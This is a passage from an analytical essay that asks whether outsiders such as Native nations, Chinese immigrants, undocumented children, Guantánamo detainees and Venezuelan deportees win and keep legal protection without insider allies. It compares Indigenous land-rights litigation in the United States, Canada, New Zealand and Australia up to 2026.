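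Neither Bickel nor Arendt gave much thought to Native nations. Bickel thought the words "subject to the jurisdiction thereof" excluded little more than ambassadors' children, which overlooks *Elk v. Wilkins*. Bot, in *The Conditions of 'Savages'?*, criticizes Arendt's repeated comparison of stateless people to "savages". The comparison is also poor because most of the peoples whom Europeans called savages had their own governments. The Cherokee, for example, had a government but no means of making Georgia respect it.

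### A missionary and a Ponca chief

After the Supreme Court refused to hear *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, the Cherokee got a second chance because Georgia prosecuted their allies. The state had forbidden white men to live on Cherokee land unless they swore to obey state law. The introduction to *Apologia of Worcester and Butler*, two missionaries' 1833 defense, suggests that Georgia wanted to stop missionaries from helping the Cherokee win support elsewhere. Samuel Worcester, a minister from Vermont, was an obvious target. According to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, he was a close friend of the Cherokee leaders and advised them on their rights under treaties and the Constitution. Georgia convicted him and ten others in 1831 and sentenced them to four years of hard labor. Nine accepted pardons, but Worcester and Elizur Butler refused so that they could appeal.

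Worcester could bring a case that the Cherokee could not. Federal law let the Court review a state conviction when the defendant argued that it violated a treaty, so he did not have to be a foreign state. William Wirt and John Sergeant, the Cherokee's lawyers from the year before, argued for him. It is less clear who paid them. According to Images of Old Hawaiʻi, a local history site, the missionaries' board hired Wirt for an earlier Cherokee defendant. However, the Cherokee Nation had retained him too.

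In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), John Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. DocsTeach's *Worcester v Georgia verdict* recounts how Georgia ignored the order to free the two missionaries, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. They stayed in prison until January 1833. By then South Carolina was threatening to defy federal tariff laws, and politicians in Washington were anxious to keep Georgia from joining it. The missionaries agreed to drop their case. In his release order, which the Cherokee Phoenix printed, the governor explained that the legislature had repealed the oath law because the country would soon have enough "well qualified inhabitants", meaning the white settlers to whom Georgia was giving Cherokee land by lottery. The missionaries resumed their work, and in 1838 the army drove most of the remaining Cherokee west.

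*Worcester* is therefore weak evidence against the membership claim. Samuel Worcester, who won the case, was an American citizen, and the ruling did not save the Cherokee, whom it mostly concerned, although their descendants' lawyers still rely on it.

Standing Bear, a Ponca chief, won a case of his own. The government had mistakenly given the Ponca's land on the Niobrara River to the Lakota, and in 1877 it moved the Ponca to what is now Oklahoma. Many died there, including Standing Bear's son. In January 1879 Standing Bear started north with about thirty people to bury his son at home. General George Crook arrested them on orders from Washington. Crook disliked the order and seems to have tipped off Thomas Tibbles, the Omaha newspaperman who later encouraged John Elk to register to vote. Tibbles found two lawyers, John Webster and Andrew Poppleton, who took the case for free.

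They petitioned for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge makes a jailer justify a detention. The government argued that an Indian could not use it. In *Standing Bear v. Crook* (1879), Judge Elmer Dundy ruled that the statute applied to persons, not just citizens, and that an Indian was a person. He found no law that allowed the army to take the group back by force. Officials obeyed, and Standing Bear eventually settled on the Niobrara again.

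They also made sure that the ruling helped almost nobody else. When Standing Bear's brother, Big Snake, left the Ponca reservation without permission, the army brought him back on the theory that Dundy's order covered only the people in that case. Soldiers killed him in October 1879 while trying to arrest him. Poppleton and Webster later argued Elk's case, and Dundy was one of the two judges who first ruled against him. Standing Bear had won his release from custody with the same lawyers and before the same judge, but Elk lost his claim to vote. Bickel's distinction would predict this difference, although letting thirty people go home was also a small concession for the government.

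### The Chinese in San Francisco

Chinese immigrants in the 1880s are harder to reconcile with the membership claim. They could not naturalize or vote, and much of the white public in California wanted them gone. They had few sympathetic reformers to help them, so they relied on trade guilds and on district associations, known together as the Six Companies. The guilds and associations raised money from their own members and hired some of the state's best lawyers. The immigrants themselves had built something close to what Epp calls a support structure.

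A San Francisco ordinance required city permission to run a laundry in a wooden building. About 310 of the city's 320 laundries were wooden, and Chinese people owned three quarters of them. The city refused all of the roughly 200 Chinese owners who applied and approved all but one of the roughly 80 others. The laundry guild paid for a test case, and in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) a unanimous Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment protects all persons in the country's territory, not only citizens. The Court also held that a law that is fair on its face violates the amendment if officials apply it this unequally. The city had to release Yick Wo and the other laundryman whose case the Court heard.

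The habeas petitions are stronger evidence than *Yick Wo* because there were so many of them. In 1882 Congress barred Chinese laborers from entering the country, and port officials in San Francisco began turning passengers away. Many went to federal court to argue that they had lived in the country before, were merchants, or were citizens by birth. Christian Fritz, in *A Nineteenth Century "Habeas Corpus Mill"* (1988), counted more than 7,000 petitions in less than a decade and found that between 85 and 90 percent succeeded. The judges did not particularly want Chinese immigration and complained about the workload, and newspapers attacked them for the results. Fritz thinks they kept ruling for the petitioners because habeas corpus gave each one an individual hearing, where the evidence was often in the petitioner's favor.

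Judges who were not accountable to any Chinese people thus admitted thousands of them against the wishes of most local voters. This contradicts the premise that officials take on the burden of protecting outsiders only when someone can punish them for refusing.

But the government then reduced what the courts could do. In 1888 Congress canceled the certificates that allowed departing Chinese laborers to return. Chae Chan Ping was at sea with one when the law changed, and in 1889 the Supreme Court upheld his exclusion, although it recognized that the law broke a treaty with China. In *Fong Yue Ting v. United States* (1893), the Court let Congress deport Chinese residents who had no certificate of residence, under a statute that required "at least one credible white witness" to support a resident's excuse. The majority said that deportation was not a punishment, so the protections of a criminal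 trial did not apply. Three years later, in *Wong Wing v. United States*, the Court held that officials could not sentence Chinese people to hard labor without a trial before deporting them. A Chinese resident accused of a crime therefore had more protection than one missing a certificate, which meets Arendt's test.

Lucy Salyer shows in *Laws Harsh as Tigers* (1995) that Chinese petitioners kept winning many cases in San Francisco into the early 1900s. In 1905 the Supreme Court made immigration officials' decisions final, even for people who claimed to be citizens, and the petitions soon dwindled.

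### Texas schools and Guantánamo Bay

In 1975 Texas stopped paying for the schooling of children who were in the country illegally, and let school districts turn them away. The district in Tyler began to charge $1,000 a year for each child. Several families sued with lawyers from the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a nonprofit that, like NARF, had started with money from the Ford Foundation. In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled for the children five to four. Even the dissenters accepted that the equal protection clause covered the children, so the justices disagreed about how good a reason Texas needed. Justice William Brennan thought it unfair to punish children for their parents' conduct, and he also warned that an underclass that could not read would harm the country.

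Texas complied, and public schools across the country have had to admit such children ever since. This victory probably cost the losing side more than any other discussed here, because schooling costs money every year. The families could not vote, but they had a national organization, and President Jimmy Carter's Justice Department had supported them in the lower courts.

The prisoners at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba were further outside the polity, since they were foreigners whom the government held abroad and called enemies. Lakhdar Boumediene had been living in Bosnia when the United States took him into custody in 2002. Lawyers from a large American firm represented him for free, while the Center for Constitutional Rights, a nonprofit, helped organize hundreds of volunteer lawyers for the other prisoners. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court held by five to four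 that the prisoners had a constitutional right to habeas corpus and that Congress had violated the Constitution by taking it away. Justice Antonin Scalia predicted in dissent that the decision would "almost certainly cause more Americans to be killed."

A judge ordered Boumediene's release that November, and he left for France in 2009. In *No Hearing Habeas* (2012), Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall found that prisoners won 59 percent of the first 34 cases after the *Boumediene* decision, but only one of the next twelve after July 2010, when the appeals court in Washington began to require judges to give the government's evidence more weight. The same appeals court had already blocked an order to bring 17 Uyghurs from Guantánamo into the United States, although they had won the right to a hearing and the government no longer claimed they were enemies.

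### The Alien Enemies Act cases

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 against Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. The act lets a president expel nationals of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". According to MS NOW's *Supreme Court splits 5-4 to grant Trump emergency relief*, presidents had used it only three times before, always in declared wars. On March 15 Judge James Boasberg in Washington ordered the government to turn back planes carrying more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. The planes did not turn back, though the administration denies violating the order.

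The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which depends mainly on donations, brought the leading cases. On April 7 the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's orders by five to four, because detainees had to file habeas petitions where the government was holding them. But it also required the government to give them notice and enough time to file. Less than two weeks later, the government seemed about to send another group from Texas without that notice and time, and the justices blocked the removal in the middle of the night. National Law Review reports that officials were already putting detainees on buses. In May, in *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025), the Court held by seven to two that about 24 hours' notice, with no information about how to contest removal, was too little.

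No appeals court ruling now settles whether Trump could use the act in this way. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in September 2025 that there was no invasion or predatory incursion. La Opinión's *Corte frena desafío a la ley que Trump invocó para deportar inmigrantes* (2026) reports that the full court later set that decision aside. In August 2026 the full court dismissed the case because the government had deported the three plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. In *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?*, Vladeck still counts the litigation as a bad defeat for the administration. As far as the public record shows, the government has not removed anyone under the act since the flights of March 15, 2025.

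The men on those flights have gained much less. El Salvador sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange in July 2025. In December Boasberg ruled that the government had denied due process to the 137 men it had deported under the act. In February 2026 he ordered the government to help those who had reached third countries return, but the order did not cover men still in Venezuela (CBS News, *Judge orders Trump administration to facilitate return of some Venezuelan migrants*). At a hearing on the government's appeal in late September, two of the three judges sounded skeptical that the men had any right to return (Associated Press, *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants*, 2026). A separate inquiry into whether officials were in contempt of court is also on appeal. Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, argues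 that senior Justice Department officials had plotted to disable judicial review.

The courts protected people who were still in the country far better than people who had already left it. The rulings also constrained the government fairly little, since it could still deport Venezuelans under other laws. In its 2025-26 term, the Supreme Court helped noncitizens much less in cases about entry or removal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Trump Administration Sweeps All of the (Other) Immigration Cases at SCOTUS* (2026) lists victories for the administration over asylum seekers at the Mexican border, Syrians and Haitians with temporary protection, and a permanent resident returning from abroad.

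If Bickel is right, outsiders should fare better in court when they challenge detention inside the country, and for a while they did. Lower-court judges ruled against the government's policy of detention without bond more than 21,150 times in a year, according to The New Republic's *Federal Court Hands Trump Major Win on Detaining People Indefinitely*. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, by ten votes to seven, stopped such rulings in its three states. Each of the three men in the case had lived in the United States for at least 14 years. The majority agreed that the men had due process rights but held that these did not include a hearing on release while their cases continued, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Judges Savaged by Colleagues Over 'Sham History'*. As in San Francisco, trial judges ruled for outsiders thousands of times until a higher court told them to stop, though the Supreme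 Court has yet to decide the present question.

### A version of the claim that could fail

A defender of the membership claim can reply that insiders helped win every one of these cases. Worcester was an insider himself. Standing Bear had Tibbles and two unpaid lawyers, and even Yick Wo had white counsel. The schoolchildren had the support of a national organization, and American lawyers worked for free for the Venezuelans and the Guantánamo prisoners.

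This reply treats very different people as allies. Counting judges would make the claim true by definition, and if a lawyer counts whenever a client can pay him, membership comes to include having money. An ally should mean an insider who takes up the outsiders' cause without being in their pay and before the court rules. The claim then becomes:

When protecting outsiders would take away something the dominant side wants to keep, courts protect them and officials carry out the rulings only if insiders have already taken up their cause without pay from the outsiders.

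The San Francisco petitions suggest that this is false. The petitioners and their associations paid for the litigation, most local voters opposed them, and thousands of people entered the country as a result. Employers and steamship companies wanted Chinese passengers, and China had a treaty with the United States, but neither fits the definition well, because the companies did not run these cases and China was an outside power.

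A more modest version of the claim is that protection outsiders win without allies lasts only until lawmakers or higher courts decide to end it. The Chinese cases support this version. A counterexample would be a people who had no unpaid insiders helping them and whose rights survived a determined effort by the national government to remove them. *Boumediene* comes closest, since the Court restored a right that Congress had just abolished, but those prisoners had the help of hundreds of volunteers.

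Famous cases are a poor sample because lawyers and historians remember them for their results. A fairer test would compare similar outsiders with and without help. New York City made a rough comparison possible when it began to pay for lawyers for detained immigrants who could not afford one. The Vera Institute of Justice (2017) estimated that 48 percent of them would win their cases, compared with 4 percent of those who had faced the same court without a lawyer. The estimate may be too high, since many of the cases were still open, but even a much smaller gap would support the weak version of the claim and show that help from insiders can matter a great deal to people who have no other kind of membership.

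### Why allies help

If outsiders depend on allies, the allies' motives matter. Some allies clearly act from conviction. Worcester, for example, stayed in prison for more than a year, though he could have left at any time by accepting a pardon.

In *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma* (1980), the law professor Derrick Bell argued that Black Americans make legal progress toward equality only when it also serves the interests of white people, especially those in power. He accepted that some white people opposed segregation on principle, but thought they were too few to bring about reform. Black lawyers had challenged segregated schools for about a century before *Brown*. Bell thought they succeeded in 1954 because segregation had by then begun to harm white interests. It embarrassed the United States in its competition with the Soviet Union, risked alienating Black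 veterans, and held back industry in the South.

Mary Dudziak found evidence for the first of these in government archives. Her *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988) quotes the Justice Department's brief in *Brown*, in which the department told the Court that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills". American embassies had been reporting for years on how foreign newspapers covered lynchings and segregation. Dudziak's later book, *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), describes the case of Jimmy Wilson, a Black American citizen whom Alabama sentenced to death for a robbery of less than two dollars. Alabama's highest court upheld the sentence in 1958. Foreigners supplied most of the pressure that saved him. Many letters came from abroad, the secretary of state wrote to the governor, and the governor spared Wilson's life.

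This is good evidence of why presidents and diplomats supported desegregation, but weaker evidence of why the judges did, since the decision in *Brown* does not mention foreign opinion.

Justin Driver's *Rethinking the Interest-Convergence Thesis* (2011) is the most thorough criticism of Bell. Driver objects that white and Black Americans do not each have a single set of interests, and that Bell leaves too little room for the choices of activists and judges. He also argues that the thesis is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always find a white interest served by a ruling that helped Black people, and can explain a ruling that did not help by saying that the interests failed to converge. The membership claim has the same difficulty with allies, and the remedy is similar. Defenders of either claim have to identify an interest that existed before the ruling and show that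 officials cared about it, as Dudziak did with the Justice Department.

Bell's thesis fits *Worcester* well. In 1832 politicians who sympathized with the Cherokee also wanted to keep Georgia loyal to the Union, and when these aims conflicted, most chose the Union. The thesis fits the San Francisco judges less well, because they seem to have had nothing to gain. American citizens also had an interest in the Venezuelan cases because, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in 2025, a government that can deport people without a hearing can deport a citizen by mistake. This shared interest is an example of Ely's virtual representation, and it probably explains why outsiders' due process rights have been more secure than tribal land.

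### Reformers who supported allotment

Allies who act from conviction can still do great harm. After his release, Standing Bear toured eastern cities with Tibbles and Susette La Flesche, a young Omaha woman who interpreted for him. Their audiences were outraged, and the tour helped start a national reform movement. In 1882 Herbert Welsh founded the Indian Rights Association in Philadelphia. It investigated corrupt agents, kept a lobbyist in Washington, and campaigned for Indian education and citizenship. It also campaigned for the General Allotment Act of 1887, which divided reservations into private plots and led to the tribes losing most of their land.

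The reformers believed that private property would protect Indians, because settlers and Congress respected a deed more than a treaty. They had some reason to believe this, given what had happened to the Cherokee. But they also thought they knew better than the tribes how Indians should live. At one of their conferences, in 1885, the minister Lyman Abbott argued that the government should break treaties that stood in the way of ending the reservations. The 1887 act let the president divide a reservation whether or not the tribe agreed.

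In 1880 a minority of the House committee on Indian affairs predicted this result. They warned that the real aim of allotment was to open Indian land to settlers, and thought it worse to do this in the name of humanity than out of greed. The National Indian Defense Association, a rival of the Indian Rights Association, asked tribes what they wanted and opposed forcing allotment on them, but it had much less influence. Bell's thesis would explain why, since the Indian Rights Association was asking for something that settlers and railroads also wanted.

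The Indian Rights Association answered to its donors and members, so the tribes could not dismiss it when they disagreed with it. Advocates for animals are even less likely to be corrected, since animals cannot contradict them. The Chinese associations paid their lawyers and could fire them, which is a reason to value their arrangement over the more generous help that Native nations received.

In 1887 the Indian Rights Association urged Congress to use its power over tribal land, but its views later changed. When Lone Wolf appealed to the Supreme Court, the association helped to pay for the case and for a prominent lawyer to argue it. He lost because the Court upheld that same power.

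## The order of events in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States

Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States grew out of British colonies and inherited English common law, but they gave Indigenous peoples citizenship, votes and lawyers at very different times. If membership brings legal protection, courts should have upheld Indigenous land and treaty rights first in the countries that admitted Indigenous people as members earliest.

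| Country | Subject status or citizenship | Effective national vote | Free access to counsel | First major court win on land or treaty rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | British subjects under colonial rule; citizens from 1947 | 1960 | 1951 | 1965 (treaty hunting); 1973 (land title, in a case the plaintiffs lost) |
| New Zealand | British subjects from 1840; citizens from 1949 | 1867 for men, 1893 for women | No general ban | 1987 (a 1901 win in London had little effect) |
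| Australia | British subjects under colonial rule; citizens from 1949 | 1962 | No national ban; Aboriginal legal services from 1970 | 1992 |
| United States | All citizens from 1924, many earlier | By 1957 in every state, though some literacy tests lasted until 1970 | Legal aid from the mid-1960s; no federal approval for most tribes from 2000 | 1905 (treaty fishing) |

The dates do not fit the claim. Māori men could vote 93 years before all status Indians in Canada could, yet Māori waited longer for a major legal win. That win came five years after the vote in Canada, 30 years after it in Australia and 120 years after it in New Zealand.

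In the United States, court victories for tribes came before membership in the polity. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winans* (1905) that two brothers who ran mechanical fish traps on the Columbia River could not stop the Yakama from crossing their land to fish, because the Yakama had kept that right in an 1855 treaty. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Court made settlers on Montana's Milk River leave enough water for the Fort Belknap reservation, where few people were yet citizens. Both rulings took something valuable from white settlers, but the federal government, a very powerful insider, had brought both suits on the tribes' behalf. The Court was willing to enforce treaties against settlers when the government asked it to, but not against Congress, as it had shown a few years earlier in *Lone Wolf*.

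### Frank Calder's lawsuit

Canada fits the membership claim better. The Nisga'a, who live around the Nass River in northwestern British Columbia, took their land claim to the province's premier in 1887. They petitioned the Privy Council in London in 1913 but never got a hearing. From 1927 to 1951, section 141 of the Indian Act kept them from freely hiring a lawyer. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Calder Case*, Frank Calder, the son of a Nisga'a hereditary chief, became the first Indigenous member of British Columbia's legislature in 1949. Status Indians gained the provincial vote only that year. In 1955 Calder became president of the new Nisga'a Tribal Council.

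Frank Calder found his lawyer, Thomas Berger, through a hunting case. *The Nishga Case* (Sanders, 1973) describes how a magistrate in Nanaimo convicted two Indigenous men of hunting out of season after their arrest with six deer in 1963. Maisie Hurley, who edited the newspaper of the Native Brotherhood of British Columbia, asked Berger, who practised in Vancouver, to handle the appeal. The provincial archivist produced a document from 1854 that had signatures but no text. The prosecution denied that it was a treaty, but three courts in turn held that it was, and in 1965 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in only a few lines.

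Berger then sued British Columbia for a declaration that the Nisga'a had never lost their aboriginal title, the right to land that comes from having occupied it before colonization. By the trial in 1969, he led the province's New Democratic Party, for which Calder sat in the legislature. A rival party ran the government they were suing. Calder testified that even the land under the Vancouver courthouse was still Indian land.

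The Nisga'a lost at trial and again on appeal. Other Indian organizations feared that a final defeat would hurt everyone and asked Calder to wait, but he refused. Sanders calls him the only Indian leader in Canada who supported the White Paper of 1969, which would have ended the treaties.

In *Calder v. Attorney-General of British Columbia* (1973), the Supreme Court of Canada split three to three on whether the Nisga'a still held title to their land. Justice Wilfred Judson held that colonial land laws had ended whatever title they had, even though the laws never mentioned it. Justice Emmett Hall replied that people who have possessed land since time immemorial are presumed to own it, and that a government can take their title away only by saying so. The seventh judge, Louis-Philippe Pigeon, did not decide the question, because he held that the Nisga'a could not sue the province without its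 permission, which they did not have. The Nisga'a lost because they could not bring the case, as the Cherokee had in 1831.

The Canadian Encyclopedia counts six judges who accepted that aboriginal title existed in Canadian law, while Sanders counts three who thought the Nisga'a had aboriginal rights. Both counts are defensible because Judson agreed that Indians had held title, since they were there when the settlers came, "organized in societies", but thought the government could end that title without telling them.

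During the 1972 election campaign, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said he doubted that aboriginal claims could be proven in law. After the ruling, he conceded that Indians "perhaps" had more legal rights than he had thought in 1969. On August 8, 1973, his minister Jean Chrétien announced that Canada would accept the principle of compensation for the loss of a traditional interest in land. Talks with the Nisga'a began in 1976. Their treaty took effect in 2000 and gave them self-government and about 2,000 square kilometers of land.

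Trudeau faced other pressures besides the ruling. He had lost his majority in the 1972 election, the Conservatives had promised to recognize aboriginal claims, and opposition members on a parliamentary committee passed a motion endorsing aboriginal rights. But Indian policy had not been a significant issue in the campaign, so gaining the federal vote in 1960 seems to have contributed little. The provincial vote may have mattered more, because Calder won his seat in the first election in which his people could vote. Berger's contribution is the easiest to identify, since he had spent eight years preparing the argument he made in the Supreme Court.

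### Māori subjects, voters and ministers

Of the four countries, New Zealand is the hardest to explain with the membership claim. In the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the British Crown promised Māori continued possession of their lands and the rights of British subjects. In 1867 New Zealand's Parliament created four Māori seats and gave all Māori men the vote, twelve years before all settler men had it. But settlers had 72 seats, and by population Māori should have had at least 14. The number of Māori seats stayed at four until the 1990s.

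Wi Parata held one of these seats from 1871 to 1876 and served as a government minister. In 1877 he sued the Anglican bishop of Wellington. Parata's people, Ngāti Toa, had given land at Porirua in 1848 for a school that the church never built, and the Crown had granted the land to the bishop. Chief Justice James Prendergast ruled in *Wi Parata v. Bishop of Wellington* that courts could not question the Crown's dealings with native title. He called the treaty "a simple nullity" as a cession of sovereignty, because he thought Māori had lacked a political body able to cede it.

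Parata held several kinds of membership, as a subject, a voter and a former minister, and he had a lawyer, but his people and other Māori went on losing land. Māori held about 80 percent of the North Island in 1860 and roughly a quarter by 1910. The government confiscated some of it during the wars of the 1860s. Much more was lost through the Native Land Court, which converted tribal land into individual interests that were easier to sell, as allotment did in the United States.

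Māori won in London in *Nireaha Tamaki v. Baker* (1901), when the Privy Council held that New Zealand's courts could hear a claim based on native title. Judges in New Zealand soon protested publicly about how the Privy Council handled such cases, and in 1909 New Zealand's Parliament provided that nobody could enforce customary title against the Crown. The judges in London had less to lose from recognizing the title than the settlers' legislature did.

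Parliament changed course in 1975, when it set up the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty. Matiu Rata, who held a Māori seat and was minister of Māori affairs, promoted the law. At first the tribunal could consider only new breaches, but in 1985 Parliament let it consider breaches dating back to 1840. The next year the government planned to transfer large areas of Crown land to state-owned companies, which might have sold the land before the tribunal could hear the claims. Parliament added a clause to the act authorizing the transfer to bar the Crown from acting inconsistently with the principles of the treaty.

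The New Zealand Māori Council, which Parliament had created in 1962, sued under that clause. In *New Zealand Māori Council v. Attorney-General* (1987), all five judges of the Court of Appeal ruled that the transfers could not go ahead without safeguards for Māori claims. Robin Cooke, the court's president, compared the Crown and Māori to partners who owe each other the utmost good faith. The Crown then agreed to let the tribunal order the return of transferred land. But the judges could enforce the treaty's principles only because Parliament had written them into the act.

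New Zealand's history counts more against the weak version of the membership claim than against the strong one. The strong version allows a people to be members for 120 years and still get no protection, but on the weak version Māori should have been better protected than peoples who could not vote. A defender could reply that four seats gave Māori too little influence, and that protection came once a Māori minister had the support of a sympathetic government. This is plausible, but Parata had been a minister a century earlier, so something else must have changed between his time and Rata's.

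### From the 1967 referendum to *Mabo*

Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders were legally British subjects long before most of them could vote. Some could vote in federal elections because their state allowed it or they had served in the armed forces. In 1962 Australia's Parliament gave the rest the right to enroll to vote. In May 1967, nearly 91 percent of voters approved a constitutional amendment that let the federal Parliament make special laws for Aboriginal people in the states and required the government to include them in population counts. The referendum did not grant citizenship or the vote, though many Australians remember it as having done so. The first Aboriginal legal service opened in Sydney in 1970, largely in response to police harassment.

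In 1971 Justice Richard Blackburn rejected the Yolngu people's claim to land in the Northern Territory where a company was mining bauxite. Parliament acted before the courts did, passing a land rights act for the territory in 1976. Aboriginal groups have since recovered about half of the territory's land under the act. Aboriginal voters were too few to get the act passed on their own, so its passage depended largely on sympathy among other Australians.

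Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people sued Queensland in 1982 over title to their islands in the Torres Strait. Three years later Queensland passed an act to abolish any title they had, retroactively and without compensation. Australia's highest court, the High Court, struck the act down by four to three in 1988 because it conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act of 1975. In *Mabo v. Queensland (No. 2)* (1992), six of the seven judges held that the common law recognized native title. The judges also held that a government grant of full private ownership extinguishes native title, so homeowners could not lose their land to native title claims.

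The Meriam owed this protection more to an international agreement than to the 1967 referendum, which gave Parliament power over Aboriginal affairs with the largest yes vote of any Australian referendum. The Racial Discrimination Act carried out a United Nations convention, and in 1982 the High Court had upheld it under Parliament's power over external affairs. The power granted in 1967 did not support the act, because the act protected people of every race.

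### What four related countries can show

Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave Indigenous people the vote over a span of nearly a century, but their courts began to uphold Indigenous land and treaty rights within 27 years of one another. Several of the most important Indigenous court victories in the United States, such as the salmon cases, also came in the 1970s. Because the rulings came much closer together than the vote did, they were probably due in part to something that affected all four countries at about the same time.

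The four countries are also not independent cases. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton pointed out that several societies may share a custom because they copied it from one another, and they then provide little more evidence than one society would. Judges in common-law countries openly borrow from one another's rulings. A New Zealand court relied on John Marshall's opinions about Indian land as early as 1847. In *Calder*, Hall praised Marshall's 1823 opinion in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, while Judson quoted the ruling against the Tee-Hit-Ton. Blackburn had relied on the appeal court's decision against the Nisga'a, and the High Court later cited *Calder* in *Mabo*. Since judges borrowed from rulings against Indigenous peoples as readily as from rulings for them, borrowing alone cannot explain why the law moved in Indigenous peoples' favor.

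Decolonization explains the direction better. By the 1960s dozens of former colonies had become independent, and their governments could embarrass the settler countries abroad. In January 1960 Prime Minister John Diefenbaker told Canada's Parliament that people had raised the Indians' lack of a vote with him during a tour of Commonwealth countries. He said giving them the vote would remove any suggestion that Canada ranked its citizens by race. Foreign opinion therefore helped produce membership itself, and may have helped produce the later court victories too.

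International human-rights norms had their clearest influence in Australia, as seen in the Racial Discrimination Act and in *Mabo*, where Justice Gerard Brennan called international law "a legitimate and important influence on the development of the common law". Their influence is harder to find in Canada, where Hall relied mainly on older common-law authorities and on the argument that judges should stop assessing Indigenous societies with the knowledge of earlier centuries.

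None of these rival causes explains which peoples got a hearing. The Nisga'a case reached Canada's highest court because Calder had a lawyer and would not give way. The change in opinion probably had more influence on when Indigenous peoples began to win, while lawyers and organizations had more influence on whether they could take advantage of that change. A people that still had no lawyers, votes or allies after about 1965 would be a better test, but none of the four countries had one by then.

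### Whether the protection lasts

On October 14, 2023, Australians rejected a proposal to put an Indigenous advisory body, the Voice, into the constitution. About 60 percent voted no, as did a majority in every state. Indigenous people are under 4 percent of the population, and remote communities where most voters are Indigenous generally voted yes by large margins. The defeat took away no existing right, and native title remains law. In 1967, voters had removed constitutional wording that set Aboriginal people apart, whereas the Voice would have given them an institution of their own. The dispute over Canada's White Paper had been about the same distinction.

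New Zealand's Parliament has no entrenched constitution to restrain it. When the Court of Appeal ruled in 2003 that Māori could seek title to the foreshore and seabed, Parliament blocked such claims the next year, and replaced that law with a more generous one only in 2011. The Treaty Principles Bill was a broader threat. ACT, a small party in the governing coalition, wanted to replace the principles that courts and the tribunal had developed with new statutory ones, subject to a referendum. Tens of thousands of people marched on Parliament in November 2024, and about 90 percent of more than 300,000 public submissions opposed the bill. On April 10, 2025, it lost by 112 votes to 11. Māori organized much of the opposition, but the margin was too large for the Māori seats to have decided the result, and it was non-Māori allies and the other governing parties who decided it.

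Canada's courts have gone furthest, and the political reaction there is the strongest current test. On August 7, 2025, Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court, the province's trial court, held that the Cowichan Nation had aboriginal title to land around a former village in what is now the city of Richmond. According to Hickling (2026), in *Case Comment*, the trial lasted 513 days and involved eighty-six lawyers. The defendants included governments and two other First Nations, the Musqueam and the Tsawwassen, so the case was not only between a weak party and a dominant one.

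MLT Aikins' *B.C. Supreme Court recognizes Cowichan Aboriginal title in landmark ruling* explains that Young declared most of the federal government's and the city's titles in the area invalid. She suspended this declaration for 18 months so that the parties could negotiate. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel private titles, and she did not. JFK Law's *Courts continue to favour negotiation over litigation to resolve major Aboriginal rights* emphasizes that private and Aboriginal title can exist on the same land under her reasoning. The province must negotiate with the Cowichan over how to reconcile the two.

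Both governments appealed. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* records that the federal government challenged four of the six findings. In June 2026 Young refused to reopen the trial for Montrose Properties, the largest private landowner in the area. Mondaq's *B.C. Court Dismisses Private Landowner’s Application To Reopen Trial Declaring Aboriginal Title* reports that she found Montrose had known of the claim since at least 2016 and had waited until after the judgment to take part.

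A month earlier, the Supreme Court of Canada had declined to hear the Wolastoqey Nation's appeal of a decision by New Brunswick's appeal court, which had refused to allow a declaration of aboriginal title over private land. CityNews' headline, *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026), overstates the decision, because refusing to hear an appeal does not settle the legal question. The refusal leaves courts in two provinces in disagreement.

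Voters in British Columbia then elected a Conservative government on October 24, 2026. The party had promised to repeal the province's 2019 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act, which commits the province to align its laws with a United Nations declaration. The legislature had passed the act unanimously. In Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Next premier pledges to work with First Nations* (2026), the political scientist Kimberly Speers suggests that the Cowichan ruling may help explain the Conservatives' strength around Vancouver, though trade, living costs and health care were much bigger campaign issues.

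The Gitxaala Nation and the Ehattesaht First Nation had successfully challenged the province's online system for registering mineral claims, partly under the 2019 act. *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case until after spring* (Powless, 2026) reports that the new attorney general asked the Supreme Court of Canada to postpone the province's appeal because the government's planned repeal of the act would make the issues moot.

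Repeal would not undo the Cowichan ruling. Quesnel, in *Repealing DRIPA won't save BC property owners*, notes that the ruling rests on section 35 of the constitution, the 1982 provision that recognizes aboriginal and treaty rights. The federal Parliament could amend that section only with the agreement of at least seven provinces with half of the country's population. Section 35 therefore protects Indigenous peoples from a hostile provincial majority, which could repeal the 2019 act on its own, although higher courts may still interpret the constitutional rights narrowly. Quesnel expects that in early 2027, around the time Young's suspension runs out, the appeal court will hear requests to put parts of the ruling on hold. Carpay, in *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners’ property titles*, gives November 2027 for the main appeal. Both are opinion writers, so these dates are less certain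 than the rest.

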